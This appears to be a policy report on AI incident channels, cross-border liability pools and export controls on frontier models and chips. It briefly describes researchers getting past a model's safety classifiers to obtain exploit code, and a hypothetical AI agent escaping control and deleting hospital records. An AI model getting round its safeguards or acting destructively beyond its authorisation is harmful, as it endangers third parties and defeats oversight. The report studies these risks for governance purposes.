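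Secrecy is a harder problem than drafting. A truthful report may reveal a weakness in the laboratory's controls, or a software flaw that the recipient could exploit before anyone fixes it. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful when tensions are high, but that its survival depends on how both sides protect sensitive information. The nuclear convention lets a state mark the information it sends as confidential. This works reasonably well for reactor data, which are of little use as a weapon. Details of how an agent broke into a power grid could help someone repeat the attack, so the first messages would probably have to describe the effects but not the method.

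China also has a record of not answering calls. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's Asia coordinator, complained in 2021 that the existing hotlines had rung for hours in empty rooms. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, and China refused. A common explanation is that Chinese officers are not allowed to speak until the leadership has settled its position. Beijing has also cut off military contacts to show displeasure, as it did after the speaker of the US House visited Taiwan in 2022. In September 2026 the two armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). That line would be separate from the one for AI incidents, and an escaped AI agent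 in a military network might require both.

Other hotlines have worked. Washington and Moscow set up a direct teleprinter link in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, by mistake. The United States sent aircraft towards it from a carrier in the Mediterranean, and President Johnson used the link to send the Soviet leadership a few lines explaining why they were flying. Moscow might otherwise have thought that the Americans were entering the war. An AI channel should prevent the same kind of misunderstanding.

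The link worked partly because both sides maintained and tested it daily. From 1988 Washington and Moscow also ran Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchanged thousands of routine notices about missile launches and other military activities. The staff therefore already knew the format and expected an answer if they had to send an urgent notice. Kelly and colleagues make a similar case for AI, calling in their title for a habit of talking before the first crisis. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggests an effort to make stability last beyond the personal relationship between the US and Chinese leaders.

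People who value the channel mostly have modest hopes for it. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal is for each side to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation difficult, but he still sees the dialogue as a way to build confidence. Chan suggests in The Straits Times that Trump's belief in the American lead makes him freer to approve such talks. If so, a Chinese breakthrough could make Washington less willing to talk just as accidents became more likely on both sides.

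The sceptics are right that the channel as it stands, an undefined promise to send messages, will not stop a crisis. Their case against building it up gradually is weaker. The two governments could begin with a weekly test message and short notices about minor incidents that are already public. These notices would reveal few secrets, and each side would learn whether the other answers. If either government refused even this, that would be a good indication that the channel would go unused in an emergency.

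Even a working channel would leave out most of the countries that AI accidents can reach. Australia, whose portal was among the first known to be affected, is not part of it. The September texts do not oblige the United States to warn Australia about an American agent or to help pay for the damage. The nuclear and health systems send warnings through an international agency to every country at risk. Once the United States and China agree on what a notice should contain, they could similarly pass each one on to the governments it concerns.

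## Paying for harm that crosses borders

Incident notification can limit the damage from an AI accident, but it doesn't compensate the victims. No treaty deals specifically with compensation for cross-border AI harm, so victims depend on national courts, the insurance of whoever harmed them, or a government's goodwill. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, points out that most work on responsible AI is about preventing harm, and that debates about liability mostly stay within national borders.

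### Obstacles for victims

In the invented incident described earlier, an AI agent running on rented servers in a second country deletes the records of thirty hospitals in a third, and four patients die. The hospitals and the patients' families first have to find someone to hold responsible, but the developer can blame the customer's careless instruction and the customer can blame the model. Tran gives a more ordinary example, in which a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on Meta's Llama model and the chatbot gives patients wrong information. The firm's liability is fairly clear, but it is legally unsettled whether Meta would be liable too.

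A court must then accept the case. Courts often hear claims about harm in their own country, but a foreign developer can object that it never did business there. The two sides may also disagree about which country's law applies. An Australian mayor faced these questions in 2023 when he considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. The claim did not go ahead.

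Victims who win in court may still not get any money. A court can normally seize only what the company owns in that court's country, which may be nothing if the company sells over the internet. To collect elsewhere, the victims must ask a foreign court to recognize the judgment. Neither the United States nor China has ratified the 2019 Hague convention on foreign judgments, which also does not cover defamation or privacy. Both countries enforce foreign arbitration awards under a 1958 convention with more than 170 parties. But arbitration requires both sides to agree to it, and the hospitals never had a contract with the developer.

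The European Union will soon remove some of these obstacles. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Courts may presume a defect when the technology is too complex for the victim to prove one. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative. But only individuals can claim under the directive, so it would cover the patients' families but not the hospitals.

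The victims' government might instead claim compensation from the developer's government. Under international law, a state is responsible for its own officials but not automatically for private companies. But it must take reasonable care to prevent activities on its territory from seriously harming other countries. In 1941, the Trail Smelter tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a private smelter that had damaged farmland in the United States. In 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania liable for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters. By the same reasoning, a government might have to pay if it knew an AI agent was hacking foreign hospitals and did nothing.

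Governments have not agreed on what reasonable care means for AI. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states accept its authority, and the United States and China do not accept it in general. After Chernobyl, no government brought a claim against the Soviet Union. Spaceflight is an exception, because a 1972 treaty makes the launching state pay for damage on the ground even if nobody was at fault. When a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars and received 3 million.

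### Sharing a sacrifice at sea

Shipping has a much older way of sharing losses. When a ship is in danger and its captain throws some of the cargo overboard to save the rest, everyone whose property is saved shares the loss. This is called general average, because "average" is an old word for a loss at sea. The World Internet Conference plan lists the rules that govern it, the York–Antwerp Rules, as a model for AI.

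Suppose the ship is worth $40 million, cargo A $35 million and cargo B $25 million, and the captain throws $10 million of B's goods overboard. The loss is 10% of the total value, so each owner bears a loss of 10%. The shipowner pays B's owner $4 million and A's owner pays B's owner $3.5 million, which leaves B's owner with a loss of $2.5 million. B's share is calculated on the full $25 million, including the goods thrown overboard, because B's owner would otherwise lose proportionally less than the others. Since every owner keeps 90% of what they had, none has a reason to resist when the captain chooses their goods.

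For AI, such a rule would be most useful in an emergency shutdown. In the hospital incident, the country with the servers may hesitate to disconnect them because its own banks use them. If other countries had agreed to share the cost, it could disconnect them at once and recover most of that cost later. The hospitals' own losses would not qualify, because *York-Antwerp Rules 2016* (2016) covers only sacrifices made intentionally and reasonably for the common safety. The owners share the loss regardless of who was at fault, but they can still sue whoever caused the danger.

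The York–Antwerp Rules for sharing losses at sea would need changes before governments could use them for AI. They exclude losses from delay and all indirect losses, which would probably be most of the cost of disconnecting a bank's servers. They also exclude pollution damage, the closest maritime equivalent of harm to outsiders. Nobody can say exactly how much a shutdown saved in forty other countries, whereas cargo has an invoice that shows its value. Everyone also has to agree in advance, because the rules are not a treaty and apply only where shipping contracts include them, as the international association of maritime lawyers, CMI (2016), notes. Cloud companies could similarly put a sharing rule into their contracts without waiting for governments.

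### Oil spills and the receivers of oil

Oil spills resemble AI accidents more closely, because the victims usually have no contract with the ship. According to IOPC Funds' *Explanatory Note* (2025), a tanker's owner is liable even without fault, with a few exceptions such as acts of war. The owner must have insurance if the tanker carries more than 2,000 tonnes of oil. Victims can claim directly from the insurer, and they sue in the country where the damage occurred. In return, the owner's liability is capped according to the ship's size, unless the owner caused the damage intentionally or recklessly.

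If this is not enough, an intergovernmental body called the 1992 Fund pays more. Its money comes from those, mainly oil companies and refineries, who receive over 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a member state in a year. The members set the levy each year according to the claims they expect. Contributions due in March 2025 came to £63 million, about four pence per tonne of oil, and the members set the next levy at £34.5 million, according to ISCO's *Summary of the IOPC Funds Governing bodies meetings*.

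A compensation fund can pay victims even when nobody can find the culprit. The barge *Gulfstream* capsized off Tobago in February 2024 with no known insurer, and some of its oil drifted 830 kilometres to the Dutch island of Bonaire. Police in Angola later detained the tug that had towed it, but the tug escaped. By March 2026, according to IOPC Funds (2026), investigators had still not identified the barge's owner, but the Fund had assessed most of the 357 claims it had received, which totalled $48.5 million, and paid out roughly $9 million, including for the clean-up in Bonaire. A similar AI fund could pay the hospitals even if the agent ran on a downloaded open-weight model and its user had disappeared.

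The Fund had 122 member states in January 2026, according to IOPC Funds (2026). The United States is not a member, and China takes part only for Hong Kong. The Fund can work without them because it collects money where the oil arrives. An AI fund could likewise charge large buyers of AI services in its member countries without the agreement of the United States or China. Members could also require proof of insurance from foreign AI suppliers, much as ports require an insurance certificate from tankers, including those from countries outside the convention.

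Such a levy has two weaknesses. Buyers would pay for the mistakes of foreign developers, who would have less reason to be careful unless they had to pay first, as shipowners do. AI use would also be harder to measure than oil, which is easy to count in tonnes when it reaches a port. A company that downloads an open-weight model may pay nobody and leave no record of how much it uses the model.

### Nuclear accidents and public money

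Under the Paris Convention, a European nuclear liability treaty with 16 parties (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy*), victims claim from the plant's operator, which lawyers call channelling, regardless of fault. A supplementary convention signed in Brussels adds public funds, and the latest limits took effect on 1 January 2022 (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, *New treaties to strengthen rights of people affected by nuclear accidents*, 2021). The French power company EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2022* describes who pays each part. The United States has a similar system under the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, which *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes as a model for AI.

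The table gives the limits per accident. The oil limits are in Special Drawing Rights (SDR), a unit of the International Monetary Fund worth $1.33 in March 2025. The oil and European figures are running totals, while the American figures are separate amounts.

| | Oil spills | Nuclear, Paris and Brussels | Nuclear, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays first | Shipowner: SDR 4.51 million to 89.77 million | Operator: at least €700 million | Private insurers: about $500 million |
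| Pays next | 1992 Fund: up to SDR 203 million | Operator's state: up to €1.2 billion | All reactor owners together: about $13 billion |
| Pays last | Supplementary Fund, 33 members in January 2026: up to SDR 750 million | All member states: up to €1.5 billion | The government |

Many other countries belong to the Vienna Convention, whose 1997 revision sets a minimum of SDR 300 million, or about $400 million, for operator liability. The worldwide Convention on Supplementary Compensation starts at the same amount and adds money from member states. None of these sums would cover a disaster like the Fukushima accident, for which compensation has run to tens of billions of dollars.

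The "operator" of an AI system is hard to identify. A nuclear plant has one owner with a lot of capital, but the firm that deploys an AI agent may be a start-up that could never pay for a disaster, and the developer may not know what its customers are doing. Tran notes that Germany and Austria objected to channelling liability to the operator in the nuclear talks, partly because it lets other negligent parties escape liability. The nuclear rule on courts would also suit AI badly. Victims sue in the country where the accident happened, which for an agent that acts in three countries might be the developer's home country or the country where a server is located. The rule for oil spills, under which victims sue where they suffered the damage, would be better for them.

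### How much pooling helps

A pool cannot reduce the average loss of its members, but it can make each member's cost more predictable. Statisticians measure how far a loss typically strays from its average by the standard deviation, written σ. They measure how closely the losses of different members move together by the correlation, ρ, which is 0 for unrelated losses and 1 for losses that always strike together. If *n* countries with the same σ and ρ divide all losses equally, the standard deviation of each country's share is

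σ√((1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*).

Suppose ten countries each have a 5% chance per year of losing $1 billion. Each country's average loss is $50 million a year, with or without a pool. If each country bears its own losses, the standard deviation of its annual loss is $1 billion × √(0.05 × 0.95), or about $218 million. Pooling changes the standard deviation as follows:

| Correlation between losses | Standard deviation of each country's share |
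|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | $69 million |
| ρ = 0.5 | $162 million |
| ρ = 1 | $218 million |

With a correlation of 1, all ten countries lose $1 billion in the same year, and pooling doesn't help because each country's share of the $10 billion total is still $1 billion. Adding members does little if the correlation is high. With a hundred countries, the figure would fall to $22 million if losses were independent, but only to $155 million at ρ = 0.5, and at that correlation no number of members could bring it below $154 million.

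AI losses could be highly correlated, because many organizations use the same few models. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80% of the models that businesses use through developer interfaces. A fault in one widely used model could hit thousands of firms in dozens of countries at once. The pool would then need outside money or savings from earlier years. The pool could also charge less to members that use a variety of models, which would lower the correlation.

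### What insurers have done

Private insurers already pool losses across borders, but they have become wary of AI. Most existing business policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, so insurers may have to pay for AI losses they didn't account for when setting premiums. Trout and colleagues estimate that in March 2026 over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from such policies.

Many insurers use standard wordings from Verisk, which in January 2026 introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies (Independent Agent, *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*). By July, lawyers were seeing more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use these clauses (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). LaPorte (2026) writes in *Who's left holding the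 risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* that regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI, including requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. Insurers outside the United States also use Verisk's wordings, and an expert quoted by the Australian trade publication Insurance News expects the 2026 renewals to give the first real indication of how many will apply the exclusions.

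Insurers may not have put the approved clause into every policy, and cyber, property and other policies may still cover some AI losses, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). Some insurers have also begun to sell policies specifically for AI, including several at the Lloyd's of London market. Trout and colleagues put the highest coverage limits at $50 million and describe the policies as expensive and often narrow.

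These exclusions matter to victims abroad because a liability insurer pays the people its customer has harmed. If a small firm's AI agent damages a foreign hospital and the firm has no cover, the hospital may win its case and still collect almost nothing. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude failures of the underlying models for now, because those are the most likely to cause losses everywhere at once. This would protect insurers from bankruptcy but leave no insurance to pay the victims of those failures. It may also lead to disputes, because without good records nobody can tell whether the model or the firm's settings caused the damage.

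### Who would cover a catastrophe

Trout and colleagues think private insurers could, with difficulty, cover AI disasters costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. For larger ones, they suggest that frontier developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as American nuclear companies have done. Each developer would then have a financial reason to watch the others. Investors could take on some of the risk through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn high interest but lose their money if a disaster happens. The government would pay for any remaining losses, and could demand safety measures and contributions in return. An earlier proposal, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), also makes the government the insurer of last resort.

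Developers would have little reason to buy so much insurance unless they expected to pay for the damage. Trout (2024) therefore argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that lawmakers should assign liability clearly and make insurance compulsory, though he does not expect insurance to replace regulation. Compulsory cover for catastrophes could also change how insurers work. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an insurer with a lot of its own money at stake would have to study the risk before losses occurred.

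These proposals mostly concern national systems, which would help foreign victims only if the law let them claim. The COVID-19 vaccine programme Covax is a more international precedent. It compensated people in poorer countries for rare serious injuries without requiring them to prove fault, and was partly funded by a charge of ten cents per dose. Tran doubts that governments could justify the same for AI, because it mainly earns money for private companies, whereas vaccines protected the public. In Tran's view, taxpayers would cover the losses while the companies kept the profits. A levy on developers would largely remove this objection, but governments would have to agree on it, and Tran expects rivalry between the United States and China to make that difficult. A country that imposed a levy alone might also fear driving its developers away.

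### Whether pooling rewards carelessness

People who do not bear the full cost of an accident have less reason to prevent it, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose one of the ten countries can cut its yearly chance of a $1 billion loss from 5% to 3% by spending $10 million a year on testing the AI in its hospitals. If it bears its own losses, the tests save it an average of $20 million a year, so they are worthwhile. If the ten countries split all losses equally, the tests save it only $2 million. Skipping them is then cheaper, but if all ten countries do so, they are all worse off.

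Tying premiums to evaluation results could restore the incentive to test. If the country's contribution fell by $20 million when its systems passed, testing would again be worth the cost. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers set prices this way because AI changes too fast for past losses to be a good guide. Insurers also have a reason to choose demanding tests, since they pay if a system passes and then fails in use. In 1894, American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment, and its mark became an informal condition for getting insurance.

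Trout's employer sells AI insurance services and maintains one of the standards insurers might use, so it would profit if insurers followed this advice. The report also gives reasons for doubt. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey had mature controls for autonomous agents. Insurers competing for customers may relax their requirements. After an accident, insurers and their customers may hire lawyers and hide the findings instead of learning from them. Tests of AI are also less reliable than tests of electrical equipment. For example, the national institutes got different scores for the same model.

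A pool can protect itself against bad tests by leaving part of each loss with the member that suffers it. If every country bore half of its own losses, testing would save the country in the example $10 million on the half it bears and another $1 million through the pool, slightly more than the testing costs. This works even if nobody can measure how safe a system is. But it gives a poor country less help after a disaster, so a pool might ask poorer members to bear a smaller part.

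The country that suffers the loss may also have had little power to prevent it. A compensation pool among countries that only use AI does not make a foreign developer more careless if that developer would never have paid anyway. The pool could make the developer more careful if it compensated victims quickly and then sued the developer on their behalf, because a company can ignore thirty hospitals in one small country much more easily than ten governments that can restrict its sales.

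## Foreign access to the most capable models and chips

Victims need less compensation if the flaws in their software are found before an attacker finds them. Frontier models are now very good at finding such flaws, but they also help attackers, so a country that controls these models has reasons both to share and to withhold them. In June 2026 the US government barred all foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. It has restricted AI chip sales to China for much longer.

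### The same skill in defence and attack

An AI model that is good at finding and exploiting software flaws is useful to both programmers and attackers. A programmer has to find a flaw before repairing it, and often writes code that exploits it to prove that it is real. An attacker takes the same two steps and then runs the code on somebody else's computer.

When Anthropic introduced Mythos in April 2026, it initially limited access to around 50 partners, mostly American companies such as Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, through a programme called Project Glasswing. By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Newswav's *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model*. Anthropic then added about 150 organizations in more than fifteen countries. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* names fifteen of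 the countries, citing the Financial Times. Most are rich allies of the United States, and India is the only developing country named.

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions to try to separate its benefits from its risks. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block dangerous cybersecurity work. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who tricked them into allowing slightly more than intended would still get nothing dangerous.

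### What Washington did in June 2026

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

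Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on a company immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule needs (Lawfare describes the procedure). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds he cited. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

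Both grounds relied on strained readings of the rules. The department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology, Mayer Brown notes, and had said in three published opinions that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. The department had also turned a regulation about hostile intelligence services into a licence requirement for Canadians and Germans. Lawfare nevertheless found the legal framework plausible on its face. An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of US export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to.

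The government acted after researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same code, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the Amazon researchers' finding. But if its tests are right, the order did not keep this ability from foreigners, because they could get it from a Chinese model. The tests do not settle whether foreigners should have access to Mythos 5, which can do far more.

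Nobody had an agreed way to judge how serious such a bypass was. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since begun drafting one, with four questions:

- How much more can an attacker do than with existing tools?
- For how many kinds of attack does the trick work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can others learn it?

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first question. A government using such a scale could still act, but foreign customers would have some idea of when it might do so.

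### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organizations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 and reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios's *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. In return, DW reports, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

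Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. Mythos 5 returned only to a set of American organizations, and foreign defenders had to wait longer. In mid-July the biggest British banks still had no date for access, although the UK branches of some American banks were already using the model, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK banks face cybersecurity risks amid restricted access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey appealed to Washington to cooperate, arguing that no country can seal itself off from systems that cross borders.

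Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos in late May, but ENISA waited more than three months to get it. By September the agency was testing Mythos 5, but Anthropic already had a newer version that ENISA could not use (Bloomberg, *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release*, 2026). The British AI Security Institute did not get the newer version either. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing.

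As of early December 2026, foreign organizations can use the current Fable model with its safeguards, but have to apply for Mythos 5.2. Security teams and life scientists apply through separate verification programmes. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* does not list eligible countries, so access depends on Anthropic's vetting. The company stores customers' prompts and the model's answers for 30 days by default to look for misuse. Since September 2025 it has refused to serve companies that are more than 50% owned by entities in China or other countries it considers adversarial, wherever those companies operate, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*.

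### How allies reacted

The order came three days before a G7 summit in France. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give approved countries or companies access to advanced American models. French President Emmanuel Macron argued that wider access was in Washington's interest, because nobody would buy American AI that might stop working at any moment (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). The European Commission warned that such measures must not be discriminatory, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

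Some European experts wanted large joint investments in European AI, while others thought Europe could not catch up and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026) reports a proposal for the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia and Singapore. Harriet Rees, an adviser to the British government on AI in banking, wanted Britain to build its own models and develop ties with AI companies in France and China.

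IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that Washington was trying to deal with a safety problem, not to cut Europe off. On this view, officials used export controls because they had no other legal tool, which is why the order was about nationality. The shutdown did affect Americans as much as anyone. But a hospital can still lose a tool it relies on, even if the government responsible means it no harm.

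### Chips for China

A developer with enough chips can eventually train its own equivalent of Mythos, so restricting access to models achieves little in the long run unless chips are scarce. In October 2022, the United States began restricting sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. The first rules included a limit on how fast a chip could exchange data with others, and the American company Nvidia designed the H800 to stay below it. The United States banned H800 sales to China in October 2023, but Chinese companies had already bought many of the chips, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them.

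President Trump has kept the controls but made exceptions. In December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, then a generation behind its best chips, to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. Under rules from January 2026, officials consider licences case by case. An exporter must have the chips tested in the United States and may send China at most half the volume it sells to American customers. Buyers must have procedures to prevent military use. None of these conditions concerns the safety of the models that buyers train.

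In November 2026 the United States tightened its chip controls again and extended them to data centres abroad. The extension matters because a Chinese company can rent chips in a third country such as Malaysia, send its data there and bring home only the trained model's weights.

China has responded partly with controls of its own. When it limited shipments of rare earths, metals that many industries need, the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China in May 2025. Hawkins reports in *US lifts chip design software curbs on China in trade deal* that the two countries agreed within weeks to ease both measures. China is also trying to rely less on American chips. It has told state-funded data centres to use Chinese ones. In January 2026 its customs officers held up deliveries of the H200, but the government later let some companies buy it under conditions.

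### What the controls have achieved

Export controls on chips have probably contributed to the roughly sevenfold American lead in computing power, though part of the lead comes from American companies spending far more. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the bans on chips, not a lack of money.

A smaller supply of chips delays a country's developers but does not stop them. If the number of operations needed for a given capability keeps falling to about a third of the previous year's level, a country with a seventh of the compute could reach the same capability about 1.8 years later without more chips, because 3^1.8 is about 7. The delay can be shorter because a Chinese company can concentrate its chips on one model and learn from published research. Kimi K2.7's success with the flaws in Amazon's report suggests that the delay is already short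 for some cybersecurity work.

### Time and leverage

Supporters say controls allow more time for safety work. The Mythos programme supports this, at least for defenders. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that some participants found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, or roughly 1,000 a day, while most attackers had no comparable model. Anthropic has not published how many of these flaws were serious or how many the participants have fixed. If each flaw took an engineer one working day to fix, fixing them all would have taken about 1,500 engineers the whole four months.

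But Anthropic gave defenders this time through its choice of users, months before the government's order. The order took Mythos 5 away from defenders as well. It did lead to a better classifier, though Anthropic might have trained one anyway after seeing Amazon's report. Chip controls gain time more slowly, and that time makes AI safer only if American developers use it for testing and safeguards, which the controls don't require.

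Controls also give Washington leverage, because it can offer to relax them. So far it has mainly used that leverage for trade. It eased controls on chip-design software in exchange for rare earths, and it allows sales of the H200 in exchange for a share of the revenue. Chip controls may have helped bring China to the September talks on AI incidents, but chips were not part of that agreement. Each exception made for trade makes it harder to convince Beijing that the remaining controls are about safety.

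### Mistrust and unequal protection

Opponents argue that controls create mistrust and encourage other countries to build their own AI. The reactions in June support this argument, but some of the plans for domestic technology were not new. On 3 June, nine days before the order, the European Commission had presented a package to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology. China had wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, though the controls gave its companies a stronger reason to buy Chinese chips. Such plans are also hard to carry out, and The Decoder notes that Europe lacks the large data centres and power generation it would need.

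The claim that controls leave poorer countries undefended is partly right. When a Glasswing partner fixes a common operating system or browser, users in Zambia get the fix too if they install it. Anthropic has also promised $35 million in credits for securing open-source software (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*), which would help users everywhere. But neither effort covers the software that Zambia's tax office wrote for itself.

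The tax office could probably afford the search if Anthropic accepted it as a customer. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that it reads and $40 per million that it writes. If searching the office's software meant reading 200 million tokens and writing 20 million, the bill would be $2,400, with $1,600 for reading and $800 for writing. Finding people to confirm the flaws and repair them without breaking the system would be harder. unwire.hk reports that Anthropic expects checking the flaws to become the bottleneck.

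### Between open release and refusal

A supplier has options between giving a model to everybody and refusing it to foreigners. The table compares three of them with open release.

| Arrangement | What the recipient gets | What the supplier keeps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged access | Early use for defenders | The choice of who comes first | Others stay exposed while they wait |
| Hosted access | Answers from a model on the supplier's servers | The weights, and the power to stop misuse | The supplier can cut off honest users too |
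| Chips for commitments | Computing power of its own | Control over later deliveries | Outsiders cannot easily see how the recipient uses the chips |
| Open weights | A permanent copy of the model | Almost nothing | Anyone can remove the safeguards |

Staged access works only while attackers lack an equally good model, so early users must repair shared software as well as their own. If most of the first users are American companies, the operators of an ally's power grid may still lack access when a rival model appears. A fairer method would rank applicants, whatever their nationality, by how many people depend on their systems and how well they can protect the model from theft. Anthropic's current expansion of Glasswing partly follows this method. According to SecurityWeek, it favours operators of critical infrastructure that meet strict security requirements, but is proceeding alongside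 US government partners.

**Hosted access** lets a supplier correct its mistakes. Anthropic could train a new classifier and apply it to every Fable user at once, which it couldn't have done if they all had their own copies. Hosted access has also already helped foreign defenders. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that ENISA used the company's models to find four flaws in software used across EU institutions. Poland's cyber response team used them to help find six in a common type of router, and the manufacturer's fixes stopped attacks the team had already observed. OpenAI has also given access to national agencies in France and Germany and to a Ukrainian ministry.

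A government using a hosted model may have to send the supplier its source code, which shows where its systems are weak. Anthropic plans to let large customers run automated monitoring on records that stay in their own infrastructure, which would reduce this problem. To be protected against a sudden cut-off, foreign users would need a promise from the US government as well as from the company. A trusted-partners agreement could, for example, let the supplier stop a suspected attacker immediately but require 90 days' notice before a hospital or power company lost access for political reasons.

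**Chips for commitments** would follow the nuclear bargain by giving countries computing power in return for safety promises. The Biden administration came close to this in January 2025 with a rule that capped chip exports to most countries but let data centres that met American security standards buy more. The Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule and has negotiated with individual countries instead. In November 2025 it approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips each to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, provided they met security and reporting requirements. These conditions are mostly meant to keep the chips from China. A safety agreement would also have to cover things like testing models before release and reporting accidents.

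Such an agreement would hold better if the supplier delivered the chips in stages. A country that received 100,000 chips at once would lose little by breaking its promises the next day. If it were to receive 25,000 a year for four years, it would lose the remaining 75,000 by breaking its promises after the first delivery. The supplier would also have to keep its promises. After June 2026, a buyer might reasonably fear that Washington would stop deliveries for some unrelated reason. Both sides' promises would be more believable if a third party judged whether either had broken the agreement.

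### Chinese open-weight models

Countries that do not want to depend on US government decisions can download an open-weight model from Moonshot AI or another Chinese developer. A ministry could then use the model to check its own software without sending the source code abroad. This is the most generous form of sharing described here, because the recipient does not have to give anything in return.

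Releasing a model for download also makes it available to criminals. Fable's classifiers run on Anthropic's servers and stop a request before the model answers it, but someone who downloads a model can run it without any classifier. A ministry could add its own filters and test the model in its own language, but many poorer countries lack the experts to do this.

Depending on Chinese models has political risks too. If Beijing limited downloads abroad, a ministry would keep the copy it already had, but that copy would become outdated as attackers moved to newer models. The ministry could use an open-weight model for everyday work and as a backup, and apply for hosted access to a stronger model to check its most important systems. It would then lose only part of its protection if either supplier withdrew.

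## Funding and training for countries without their own AI industry

A health ministry can download an open-weight model for free but be unable to use it because it lacks reliable power, computers, data in its patients' languages or staff who can recognize a dangerous answer. Low- and middle-income countries may still have a lot to gain from AI. The World Bank estimates that it could make 16.2% of jobs in these countries much more productive, close to the 18.7% in rich countries, according to The Corner's *World Bank sees AI as opportunity for developing countries*. Governments, companies and foundations have offered help, but several of the largest offers are still only announcements.

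### What these countries lack

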